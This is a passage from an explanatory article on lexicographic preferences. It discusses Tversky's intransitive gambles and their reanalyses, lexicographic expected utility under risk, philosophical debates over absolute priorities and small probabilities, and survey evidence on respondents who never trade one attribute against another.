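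Manzini and Mariotti turn this reasoning into an exact condition, *reducibility*. It requires that for any collection of menus, there are two alternatives x and y such that removing y from a menu that contains x never changes the choice, provided the shorter menu is also in the collection. If the set of alternatives is finite and we know the choice from every possible menu, a sequence of semiorders can produce the choices if and only if the choices are reducible.

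Ordinary utility maximisation requires much more than reducibility, because removing *any* unchosen alternative must leave the choice unchanged. Under reducibility, x can make y irrelevant without being chosen. In one of their examples, a diner ignores steak tartare at any restaurant that also serves pizza, perhaps because pizza suggests an unsophisticated kitchen. The diner may then order neither dish.

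### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to bring out a cycle. Each paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff ($) | Average winnings ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Each gamble was on a card that gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. A student who ignored differences of 1/24 would go by payoff and prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But if she noticed the 4/24 difference between a and e, she would prefer e to a.

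In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates made each of these five comparisons three times. Tversky kept the eight who chose the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

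People sometimes choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that someone who usually chooses x over y and y over z also usually chooses x over z.

Six of the eight students violated this condition, always in the predicted direction. The first student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. Statistical tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five students and the lexicographic semiorder for only one. One student explained that he went by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

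The finding that these students made cyclic choices still holds, but because they were screened, six out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. A follow-up with 36 unscreened students gives a better idea: 13 met the screening criterion. When Tversky doubled the steps in probability, making them harder to ignore, only six did.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students after screening and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent tolerance. About 31 per cent of the triples of applicants produced cycles, against 20 per cent expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30 per cent under a lexicographic semiorder. However, the instructions came close to suggesting the rule by telling students that intellectual ability would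 naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

Cycles can also arise when people trade attributes off but give large differences more than proportional weight, so, as Tversky pointed out, cycles do not prove that people follow a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose our employer counts a difference of d points on the test as d³/10 and a difference of d years of experience as d. Then y beats x by 1 to 0.8, z beats y by the same margin, and x beats z by 6.4 to 2. This is the same cycle as before, but enough experience can now make up for any gap on the test.

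### The dispute over the results

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the gambling data and found that only one student's violation was statistically significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explain that Tversky had used a standard statistical distribution that does not apply to hypotheses made up of inequalities. They found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion again. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this analysis left out the model they consider most plausible, in which a person's preferences are always transitive but change over time.

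They illustrate this model with an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings by distance are:

- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

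Changing preferences of this kind still have to satisfy another condition. If someone chooses x over y with probability p, and y over z with probability q, both preferences must hold together at least p + q − 1 of the time. Whenever they do, a transitive person also prefers x to z. This gives the *triangle inequality*:

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

Tversky's first student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30 per cent of the time. He did so only three times out of 20, or 15 per cent, but with so few choices the shortfall could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, they found a significant violation for only one of the eight students, who was not the first student.

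They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois, who again made 20 choices per pair. One set of gambles had Tversky's probabilities with payoffs adjusted for inflation, a second had equal average winnings, and a third had prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. But both came from the same student, who may really have had cyclic preferences.

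Someone whose preferences are never transitive can still pass the test. If she followed the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x half the time and its reverse the other half, she would choose each alternative in every pair 50 per cent of the time, which satisfies all the triangle inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data, but think their simpler model is preferable.

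In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tried to avoid this difficulty by looking at whole patterns of choice. They showed each pair of Tversky's gambles twice to hundreds of people and estimated how often people made mistakes from how often they changed their answers. If a person errs with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32 per cent implies an error rate of 20 per cent. Someone with truly cyclic preferences should usually repeat the cycle when shown the pairs again, while a cycle caused by mistakes should usually not recur.

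With probabilities given as numbers, only five of 417 students showed the predicted cycle among a, c and e twice, as did one of 327 students who saw prizes 100 times as large. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second were intransitive in either direction. Most people preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning even when the chances differed by only about four percentage points, so they were not ignoring the small differences.

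When a second experiment showed the probabilities only as pie charts, the estimate was about 6 per cent. Adding the numbers to the charts brought it below 2 per cent. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that some people saw two similar slices as equal and then weighed probability against payoff in the usual way.

They also ran a test that could distinguish this explanation from a lexicographic semiorder. People chose between a gamble paying $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one paying $4.25 or $3.25, with the same chance of the larger prize in both. Under a lexicographic semiorder, a probability that is equal in both gambles cannot affect the choice. But most people chose the safer gamble when the chance of the larger prize was 5 per cent and the riskier one when it was 95 per cent. Even among the 37 people who met Tversky's criterion for intransitivity, 26 switched this way every time.

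These rates are much lower than in some earlier studies. Montgomery classified 33 per cent of participants as intransitive in 1977, and Budescu and Weiss 36 per cent in 1987, both using Tversky's screening criterion, which accidental cycles can also meet. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found 8 to 12 per cent among their students by a similar standard, and 24 per cent in a group recruited online. They could not fully explain the gap, but thought Tversky's separate cards might have made the discs harder to compare than charts lined up on a screen.

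Later evidence mostly counts against the lexicographic semiorder as a description of how people choose between gambles. Birnbaum (2010) used three new tests and found few people whose choices fitted any version of it. *Risky decision making* (2016) also calls the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity indecisive.

Cycles can be common with other gambles, however. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on a paradox. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. With lotteries like these, a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. This is evidence against transitivity in general, but it does not support a tolerance, because the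 paradox does not come from ignoring small differences. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations of intransitive choices with and without trade-offs.

### Boundary effects or cycles

Few people show Tversky's cycle, but that does not make a tolerance safe to adopt as a rule. Nor can a better rule combine the advantages of both repairs. Suppose the tenant wants floor area to decide when two flats differ by more than one square metre, and rent to decide when they differ by one square metre or less. She then prefers a flat of 99 square metres at 999 a month to one of 100 at 1000, a flat of 98 at 998 to the one of 99, and so on down to 50 square metres at 950. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the last flat to the first, giving up half the space to save 50 a month. But these two flats differ by 50 square metres, so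 floor area should decide and she should prefer the first.

Bands avoid the cycle by letting floor area decide the one-metre steps that cross a boundary. With a tolerance, rent decides every step, so the cycle remains. If the tenant only ever compares two flats, no cycle can form, and a tolerance spares her the boundary effects. To sort a long list, she needs bands or a satisfactory level.

Other people can exploit either rule. If she uses bands, a landlord whose flat measures 69.9 square metres has good reason to measure it again in the hope of reaching the next band. If she uses a tolerance, the order in which she sees the alternatives can decide the outcome. An employer who interviews x, y and z one at a time, comparing each new applicant with her current favourite and keeping the better one, will always hire the last one she sees.

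## Lexicographic priority under risk

So far, the tenant has known the level of every attribute before choosing. Often people know only how likely each outcome is, so they choose between *lotteries*. A lottery p gives each outcome c a probability p(c), and the probabilities add up to 1. We can mix lotteries p and q by playing p with probability α and q otherwise, which we write as αp + (1 − α)q.

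### The Archimedean axiom

The standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, ranks lotteries by *expected utility*. This is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

u(p) = sum of p(c) × u(c) over all outcomes c.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives three axioms that hold exactly when a preference over lotteries has this form.

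1. *Order*: the preference is a weak order.
2. *Independence*: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for any lottery r and any α above 0, and the same goes for indifference. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one never changes their order.
3. *The Archimedean axiom*, also called continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Unlike the Archimedean axiom that Georgescu-Roegen rejected, which concerned amounts of goods, this one concerns probabilities. It means that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always worth taking for a chance of the best.

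Suppose a patient cares first about surviving an operation and second about avoiding a scar, and scores each as 1 or 0. Let A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 0). She prefers A to B and B to C. A mixture that gives C with probability p and A otherwise gives her a 1 − p chance of survival, while survival is certain with B. If survival has priority, she prefers B for every p above 0. At p = 0 the mixture is A, which she prefers to B. No mixture of A and C is therefore as good as B, so the continuity axiom fails.

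The axiom fails only if survival keeps its priority when chances of survival are at stake. Her ranking of the three sure outcomes is not enough, because someone with utilities of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C ranks them the same way but would accept any risk of death below one in three to avoid the scar.

Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, splits the axiom into two halves. When p ≻ q ≻ r, the upper half requires that some mixture of p and r with a positive chance of r be preferred to q. The lower half requires that q be preferred to some mixture of p and r with a positive chance of p. The patient violates the upper half with A, B and C. She violates the lower half with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), because she prefers any chance of surviving with a scar to certain death without one. Nakamura proves that a weak order satisfying independence meets both halves or neither.

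### A list of expected utilities

If we drop the Archimedean axiom but keep order and independence, one expected utility may no longer be enough, but an ordered list of them is. The preference then has the form

p ≽ q if and only if (u₁(p), …, u_K(p)) is at least as high as (u₁(q), …, u_K(q)) in lexicographic order,

where each uₖ(p) is an ordinary expected utility. According to Nakamura, Melvin Hausner first proved a result of this kind in 1954. Hausner's list can be infinite if there are infinitely many outcomes. In 1971 Fishburn added an axiom that keeps the list finite and showed how to construct it directly. With n outcomes, n − 1 utility functions are always enough.

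Representing the patient's preferences takes two utility functions. The first, u₁, is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The second, u₂, is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The mixture, which gives A with probability 1 − p and C with probability p, has expected utilities (1 − p, 1 − p), while B has (1, 0).

Independence still holds because mixing two lotteries with r adds the same amount to both scores at every place in the list and multiplies each difference by α. The first place where the scores differ therefore stays the same, and the mixture containing the preferred lottery is still preferred.

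Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof that the list exists. They describe each lottery by its first n − 1 probabilities, which determine the last. By independence, the differences p − q for which p ≻ q form a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The cone does not contain zero, so some flat surface through zero has the whole cone on one side, although part of the cone may lie in the surface. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives u₁. The differences in the surface come from pairs that u₁ ties. They form a cone with fewer dimensions, which gives u₂ in the same way, and the process ends after at most n − 1 steps.

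Chipman used a lexicographic list of utilities to describe investors who fear ruin. Let u₁ be 0 for ruin and 1 for anything else, and let u₂ be wealth. The investor minimises the chance of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among the options that tie.

| Portfolio | Possible wealth (thousands) | Chance of avoiding ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 for certain | 1 | 20 |
| Q | 20 or 50, with equal chances | 1 | 35 |
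| R | 100 with probability 0.999, −10 (ruin) with probability 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.89 |

The ranking is Q ≻ P ≻ R. No increase in R's top prize would change this.

Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching some target wealth. This could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose only a lottery win would bring her up to the target, and an uninsured house fire would leave her below it even if she won. Then a ticket and fire insurance both improve her chance of reaching it.

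Because later utilities in the list only break ties, the list can represent some rules that do not look like expected utility. In Nakamura's example, a person prefers the lottery with the higher average payoff and, if the averages tie, the one with the lower variance. Variance is not an expected utility, because it depends on the square of the average. But she compares variances only when the averages are equal, and then the lottery with the lower variance also has the lower average of x², where x is the payoff. So u₁ = x and u₂ = −x² represent her preference.

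### Lexicographic probabilities

Blume and colleagues also apply lexicographic order to beliefs instead of values. A *lexicographic probability system* has one utility function and an ordered list of probability distributions over states of the world. The person compares two acts by their expected utility under the first distribution, and uses the second only if the acts tie.

Suppose a gambler cares only about money. Her first probability distribution over the results of a coin toss gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and her second gives probability 1 to the coin landing on its edge.

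| Bet | Heads | Tails | Edge | First expected utility | Second expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| y | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| z | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

She ranks them z ≻ y ≻ x. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who assigned the edge zero probability would be indifferent between x and y, although y is never worse and could be better. The gambler behaves as if the edge had an infinitesimal probability, so she would prefer z to y even if y paid a million on the edge. Game theorists use these systems to model players who are sure that an opponent will not make a certain move but still need a sensible plan in case the opponent makes it.

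The gambler cares about only one attribute, money, so she gives no attribute priority over another. The objection from risk applies to people like the patient and the investor, who rank the attributes they value.

### The objection from small probabilities

Risk undoes Rawls's remedy of limiting strict priority to requirements that can be met in full. Survival is a yes/no matter, but the chance of survival can be any number from 0 to 1, and two routes to work rarely carry exactly the same risk of a fatal accident. The argument runs as follows:

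1. Someone who compares expected utilities lexicographically chooses the option with the smaller chance of a top-priority loss, however small the difference and whatever else is at stake.
2. Almost any two options differ at least slightly in that chance.
3. So lower attributes almost never affect the choice.
4. But a tiny extra chance of such a loss is often worth accepting for the sake of lower attributes.
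5. Therefore people should not compare risky options in this way.

Premise 1 follows from the form of the list, and 3 follows from 1 and 2. Huemer (2010) supports premise 2 in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* by pointing out that nearly every claim about the world has some nonzero probability on a person's evidence. This shows only that almost every act carries some risk, whereas premise 2 requires the risks to be unequal. But risks would be exactly equal only by coincidence. Rounding every risk to the nearest one in a million would produce more ties, but it would also introduce the boundary problems of fixed bands.

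For premise 4, Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Suppose the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing somebody. With deaths ranked first and headaches second, driving scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). The rule therefore requires staying at home, and would even if the trip relieved a million headaches, though many people would drive to relieve just one.

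Some critics represent the priority of life by giving a death a utility of minus infinity, which has an even worse result. Any chance of death then makes an option's expected utility minus infinity, so a doctor would have no reason to choose a drug with a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal reaction over one with a 20 per cent chance. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, and Martin Smith both avoid this problem by using the list, which scores the drugs −0.00000001 and −0.2, but the list doesn't help with the drive.

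A defender can reject premise 1 by giving up priority when the risk is low enough. Huemer asks how low the risk would have to be, using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. If the ban applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, courts can never convict anyone. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it will almost never apply, so the defender needs a threshold somewhere in between.

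### Ignoring small risks

With a threshold t, a person drops every outcome less likely than t, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and compares the lists as before. If t is 1 in 50 million, the fatal crash drops out. Driving then scores (0, 0), which beats (0, −1).

Lee-Stronach proposes choosing the threshold that would give the best expected results as a general policy, with results still judged by the top priority first. The best threshold depends on the stakes, the quality of the evidence and how much time there is. An official who investigated every far-fetched danger would probably protect the public less well. This is a good reason to ignore risks that nobody has time to assess, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk of the drive, which the driver already knows and could take into account without extra time or effort.

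Ignoring an outcome can also lead to a worse result on the top priority. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, an official decides whether to raise a speed limit, putting public safety first and passenger satisfaction second.

| Option | If pedestrians are careless | If they are careful | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (−1000, 1), probability 0.001 | (0, 1), probability 0.999 | (−1, 1) |
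| Keep the limit | (−2, −1), probability 0.45 | (0, −1), probability 0.55 | (−0.9, −1) |

Keeping the limit is better for safety. If the threshold is just above 0.001, the official ignores the first disaster. Raising the limit then scores (0, 1), so she raises it. The expected harm to public safety is then 1 instead of 0.9. With the same threshold, she would still raise the limit if the disaster were ten times as bad. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes reduces this problem, but then she has to assess how bad an outcome is before she can ignore it.

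Martin Smith also objects that the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give her friend a random pill from a pile of 100 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If "she picks a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold of 1 in 50 million. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so she can ignore them all. If she also treats each painkiller as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and she has nothing left to compare.

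Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need explaining. Picking a poisoned pill would not, however finely the outcome is divided. The drawback is that this approach can treat equal chances of death differently. If only one of the 100 million pills were poisoned, giving the friend a pill would be exactly as dangerous as the drive, but she could ignore only the drive's risk.

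Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from a weaker principle. Someone has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. From best to worst, the possible results are keeping a promise, going to the game having made no promise, painting having made no promise, and breaking a promise. If the chance that he promised is exactly 1/2, the probabilities are:

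| Result at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Going to the game, no promise made | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Painting, no promise made | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach two of them, so he should paint. Below 1/2, the game becomes more likely to reach the second level, so this no longer holds. The argument uses only the order of the results, so infinite utilities are unnecessary. But a threshold of 1/2 would be alarming in a criminal court, where it would allow a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney therefore treats it as a minimum standard, and allows people to add stricter ones.

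### Permissible risks that add up

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for any threshold. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Shooting a deliberate killer is right, but shooting someone unaware of the danger is absolutely forbidden.

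Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each of the two skiers independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permitted, because the risk is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91² = 17.2 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

Huemer argues that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, because then it is right to cut the first wire only if you don't cut the second.

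Two choices can also be wrong separately but right together. Suppose a donor has $20,000 and thinks a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of modest help for the poor, as long as the chance of getting one is above 10 per cent. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a 9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece with the money. Either gift on its own falls below the 10 per cent threshold, so that money should go to the poor instead. Together the gifts have a 17.2 per cent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so she should make both.

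### Priorities over acts and rules

Some defenders apply the priority to what a person intends instead of what might happen. For example, the absolute form of the doctrine of double effect forbids intentionally harming innocent people, but may allow harm that a person foresees but does not intend. A driver knows that she does not intend to kill anyone, so she can drive to the pharmacy without violating the ban.

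This works for accidents but not for the skiers, because the shooter intends to harm them and is unsure only whether they are innocent. A defender could say the ban covers only people who intend to harm someone *innocent*. Huemer replies that this would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot's plan would work just as well if everybody in the city were a soldier, so he does not need his victims to be innocent. To condemn him, the doctrine has to forbid intentionally harming people who are probably innocent, which again requires a threshold.

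Applying lexicographic priority to the choice between rules creates a different problem. A court might have a rule to convict only when guilt is very likely, and never knowingly convict an innocent defendant. But any such rule will lead to some wrongful convictions over many trials. If avoiding them has absolute priority, the best rule is to convict nobody.

### Limits on a whole series of acts

The threshold could instead apply to everything a person does. After shooting one skier, she has used up most of her 10 per cent and must not shoot the other. This removes the conflict, because shooting the second skier is now right only if she has not shot the first. But which ten people she saves may depend only on which skier she saw first.

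Huemer objects that the limit would also make criminal justice impossible. Suppose each person a court convicts has a 0.01 per cent chance of being innocent. The chance of at least one wrongful conviction would pass the 10 per cent limit at the 1,054th conviction, and the court would have to stop. If the limit applied to each juror separately, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. With a limit of 5 per cent, a juror who had already accepted a 4 per cent chance of convicting an innocent person would need to be about 99 per cent certain of guilt in the next trial, while a new juror would need to be only 95 per cent certain.

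Another proposal limits the risk to each individual, so courts can convict many people as long as no particular person faces too high a risk of undeserved punishment. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war in one of two ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10 per cent, he must not shoot the brother, but he may let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10 per cent.

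Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and to allow any combination of permissible choices, so the shooter may kill both skiers. She may even do so with one bullet, because she is still making two decisions. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she faces a single choice with a 17.2 per cent risk, and she must let all twenty people die. So whether she may shoot both with one bullet depends on whether she could have shot just one of them.

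Tarsney accepts this cost because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose it is permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each take that risk, although the probability that at least one innocent person will die is about 99.996 per cent. It is hard to see why one person may not take the same thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once by pressing a single button. She can then expect to kill ten innocent people and save 10,000. If that is permissible, it seems arbitrary to forbid killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the step from many separate choices to a single choice.

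### Giving the top priority a finite weight

Huemer would rather give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, one that happens with probability p has weight p × W. The case of the skiers then creates no conflict. The expected benefits of the two shots add together, and so do the expected harms, so if each shot is worth taking on its own, it is also worth taking both.

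Huemer's formula also implies that driving to the pharmacy to cure one headache is worthwhile only if a death is less bad than 100 million headaches. Anyone who accepts the formula and thinks the drive is justified must therefore accept that killing one person is better than letting 100 million people have a headache. Martin Smith notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered it "obviously true" that no number of headaches could outweigh a life. Someone who agrees with her but would still make the drive has to reject Huemer's formula and needs some way of ignoring the risk.

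## How people choose, and how often ignoring trade-offs changes the choice

Most research on whether people refuse trade-offs relies on surveys. In a *choice experiment*, people make a series of hypothetical choices between options that differ on several attributes, such as trips with different fares and travel times. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much of one attribute people would give up for more of another. Some people always choose the option that is best on their favourite attribute, such as the fastest trip. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, call this lexicographic answering, whatever the reason for it. It is common, but people without a lexicographic preference can easily answer this way too.

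### Paying to save a forest

In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, Spash and Hanley (1994) surveyed 125 students at the University of Stirling and about 200 members of the public. Respondents imagined that Crannoch Wood, a Scottish pine forest with rare birds and mammals, would be felled unless public donations saved it. They stated the largest one-time donation they would make, and those who would give nothing gave a reason. They then said whether wild animals (or, in other versions of the survey, plants or ecosystems) have a right to protection regardless of the cost to society.

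Of the 198 members of the public in the analysis, 148 believed in such a right, but 102 of these still named a sum they would pay. The other 46, or 23.2 per cent of the sample, refused. Spash and Hanley class these 46 as having lexicographic preferences. They also report a similar figure from a 1991 American survey on eagles, turkeys, coyotes and salmon, in which about a quarter of the sample put wildlife first once they had a minimum income.

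Refusing to pay is an odd sign of lexicographic priority, though, because someone who ranked the forest above money would give everything she had to save it. Spash and Hanley suggest that she might offer nothing as a protest against putting a price on a species' right to exist. But 31 of the 46 said that the law should protect biodiversity so that people don't have to pay, which could be a view about who should pay.

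A better test would be to ask people how much compensation they would accept for losing the forest, because someone who gives the forest strict priority would refuse any sum. Spash and Hanley did not have the funding to ask this. Many of their respondents may also have been forming their views as they answered, since 71 per cent of the public sample were totally unfamiliar with the official definition of biodiversity.

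### Always the fastest or always the cheapest

Travel surveys are easier to interpret because most people have often had to choose between saving time and saving money. Killi and colleagues analysed three Norwegian surveys from 2002 and 2003. Each question offered two trips described by three or four attributes, and the questions came in sets of six or nine. Killi and colleagues counted a set of answers as lexicographic if the person always chose the trip that was best on one particular attribute.

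| Group | Questions per set | Lexicographic answers | Most common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 9 | 21–24% | Travel time |
| Public transport users in Oslo | 6 | 26–33% | Price |
| Bus passengers in Tønsberg | 6 | 22–30% | Price, changes of bus, delays |
| Car drivers in Tønsberg | 6 | 41% | Parking fee |

Chance explains few of these answers. Someone who picks trips at random will choose the trip that is better on a given attribute in all six questions one time in 64. With three attributes, this happens for one of them less than 5 per cent of the time. Killi and colleagues note that their shares, apart from the drivers in Tønsberg, are at the lower end of those in earlier studies, including one by the economist Kjartan Sælensminde.

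Respondents could say that they "definitely" or "probably" preferred a trip. A stricter definition that counts only "definitely" answers lowers the shares to 9–18 per cent in Oslo and 23 per cent among the Tønsberg drivers.

Few people answered lexicographically throughout. In each of the three sets, between 17 and 22 per cent of the car commuters always chose the fastest trip, but only 8.3 per cent did so in all three. Some may have changed their approach between sets, but occasional slips could also explain the drop. A driver who means to choose the fastest trip every time, but slips in 5 per cent of questions, has a 63 per cent chance of completing a set of nine without a slip and only a 25 per cent chance of completing all 27.

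Mistakes like this seem to be common. Rouwendal and de Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, found many inconsistent answers that looked like incidental errors. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, report a Danish survey in which 54 per cent of 2,197 people contradicted themselves, for example by paying a high price to save time in one question and refusing a lower price in another. The survey had only two attributes, time and cost. About 16 per cent always chose the cheaper route, and about 6 per cent always chose the faster one.

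In *Trade-offs between location and waiting times in the provision of health care*, Ryan, McIntosh and colleagues (2000) sent a choice experiment to 1,000 residents of the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, asking whether they would travel to the mainland for surgery if the wait was shorter. Only 30 per cent switched between the island and the mainland depending on the wait and the travel cost. This group preferred the island but would travel if surgery was at least 3.9 months sooner. Another 48 per cent always chose the mainland, and about a fifth would not travel at all.

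Those who always chose the mainland may have put waiting time first. Or they may have trusted mainland hospitals more, or thought each trip saved enough time to be worthwhile.

### Three questions and four tenants

Such answers are ambiguous. For example, a researcher might ask tenants to choose between a flat with a shorter commute and one with lower rent.

| Question | Closer flat | Cheaper flat | Rent saved per extra minute |
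|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes, 1000 | 30 minutes, 900 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 minutes, 1050 | 35 minutes, 850 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 minutes, 1100 | 40 minutes, 800 | 15 |

Four tenants choose the closer flat every time, for different reasons.

- Ana has a lexicographic preference, with commute first and rent second.
- Beth weighs the two attributes and thinks a minute's commute is worth 30 a month.
- Carla cares only about the commute.
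- Dina thinks a minute is worth only 5 a month, so on reflection she would prefer the cheaper flat each time. But she is in a hurry and looks only at the commutes.

The three questions can't distinguish these tenants because, as Hess and colleagues explain, each choice sets only a lower or an upper limit on what a minute is worth. If a tenant chooses the closer flat when she could have saved 20 a month per extra minute, a minute is worth at least 20 to her, and if she rejects the closer flat, it is worth at most 20. A tenant who chooses the closer flat every time never reveals an upper limit, so she could value a minute at 21 or 2,000, or refuse to trade at all.

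Two more questions distinguish between the first three tenants. Question 4 offers the same commute at different rents, and question 5 offers a much lower rent for one extra minute of commuting.

| Tenant | Question 4: 30 minutes at 900 or 30 minutes at 800 | Question 5: 29 minutes at 1200 or 30 minutes at 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheaper | Closer |
| Beth | Cheaper | Cheaper |
| Carla | No preference | Closer |

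Question 4 is the test of strong monotonicity that Goswami and colleagues suggest. Carla might pick the cheaper flat by chance, so the researcher should ask several similar questions or let her answer "no preference".

Question 5 can rule out lexicographic preference but cannot prove it. A tenant who valued a minute at 500 a month would answer as Ana does. A better offer would show that she is not lexicographic, but some finite value of time could explain refusing any offer, however good.

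No question of this kind reliably identifies Dina, because she may keep comparing only commutes. The researcher has to change the conditions instead, perhaps by giving her more time or repeating question 1 with a real lease at stake. The researcher can also ask people to think aloud as they answer. *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, 2009) used this method to check whether answers that seemed to violate the axioms of utility theory really did.

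### Heavy weights and narrow ranges

Killi and colleagues think most of the lexicographic answers in their surveys came from people like Beth. The surveys usually set an attribute's best and worst levels 25 per cent either side of its value on the respondent's normal trip. Someone with a ten-minute journey and a low fare was therefore choosing between small differences, and may have seen no fare low enough to make up for a slower trip.

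The respondents' other answers support this explanation. Before making their choices, they rated how much the difference between the best and worst levels of each attribute mattered. Among the car commuters, 77 per cent of lexicographic answers concerned an attribute whose range the person had rated "very important", compared with 42 per cent for those who traded. Among those who always chose the fastest trip, the share who gave the range of travel times that rating fell from about 86 to 66 per cent when the range narrowed from ±25 per cent to ±10 per cent.

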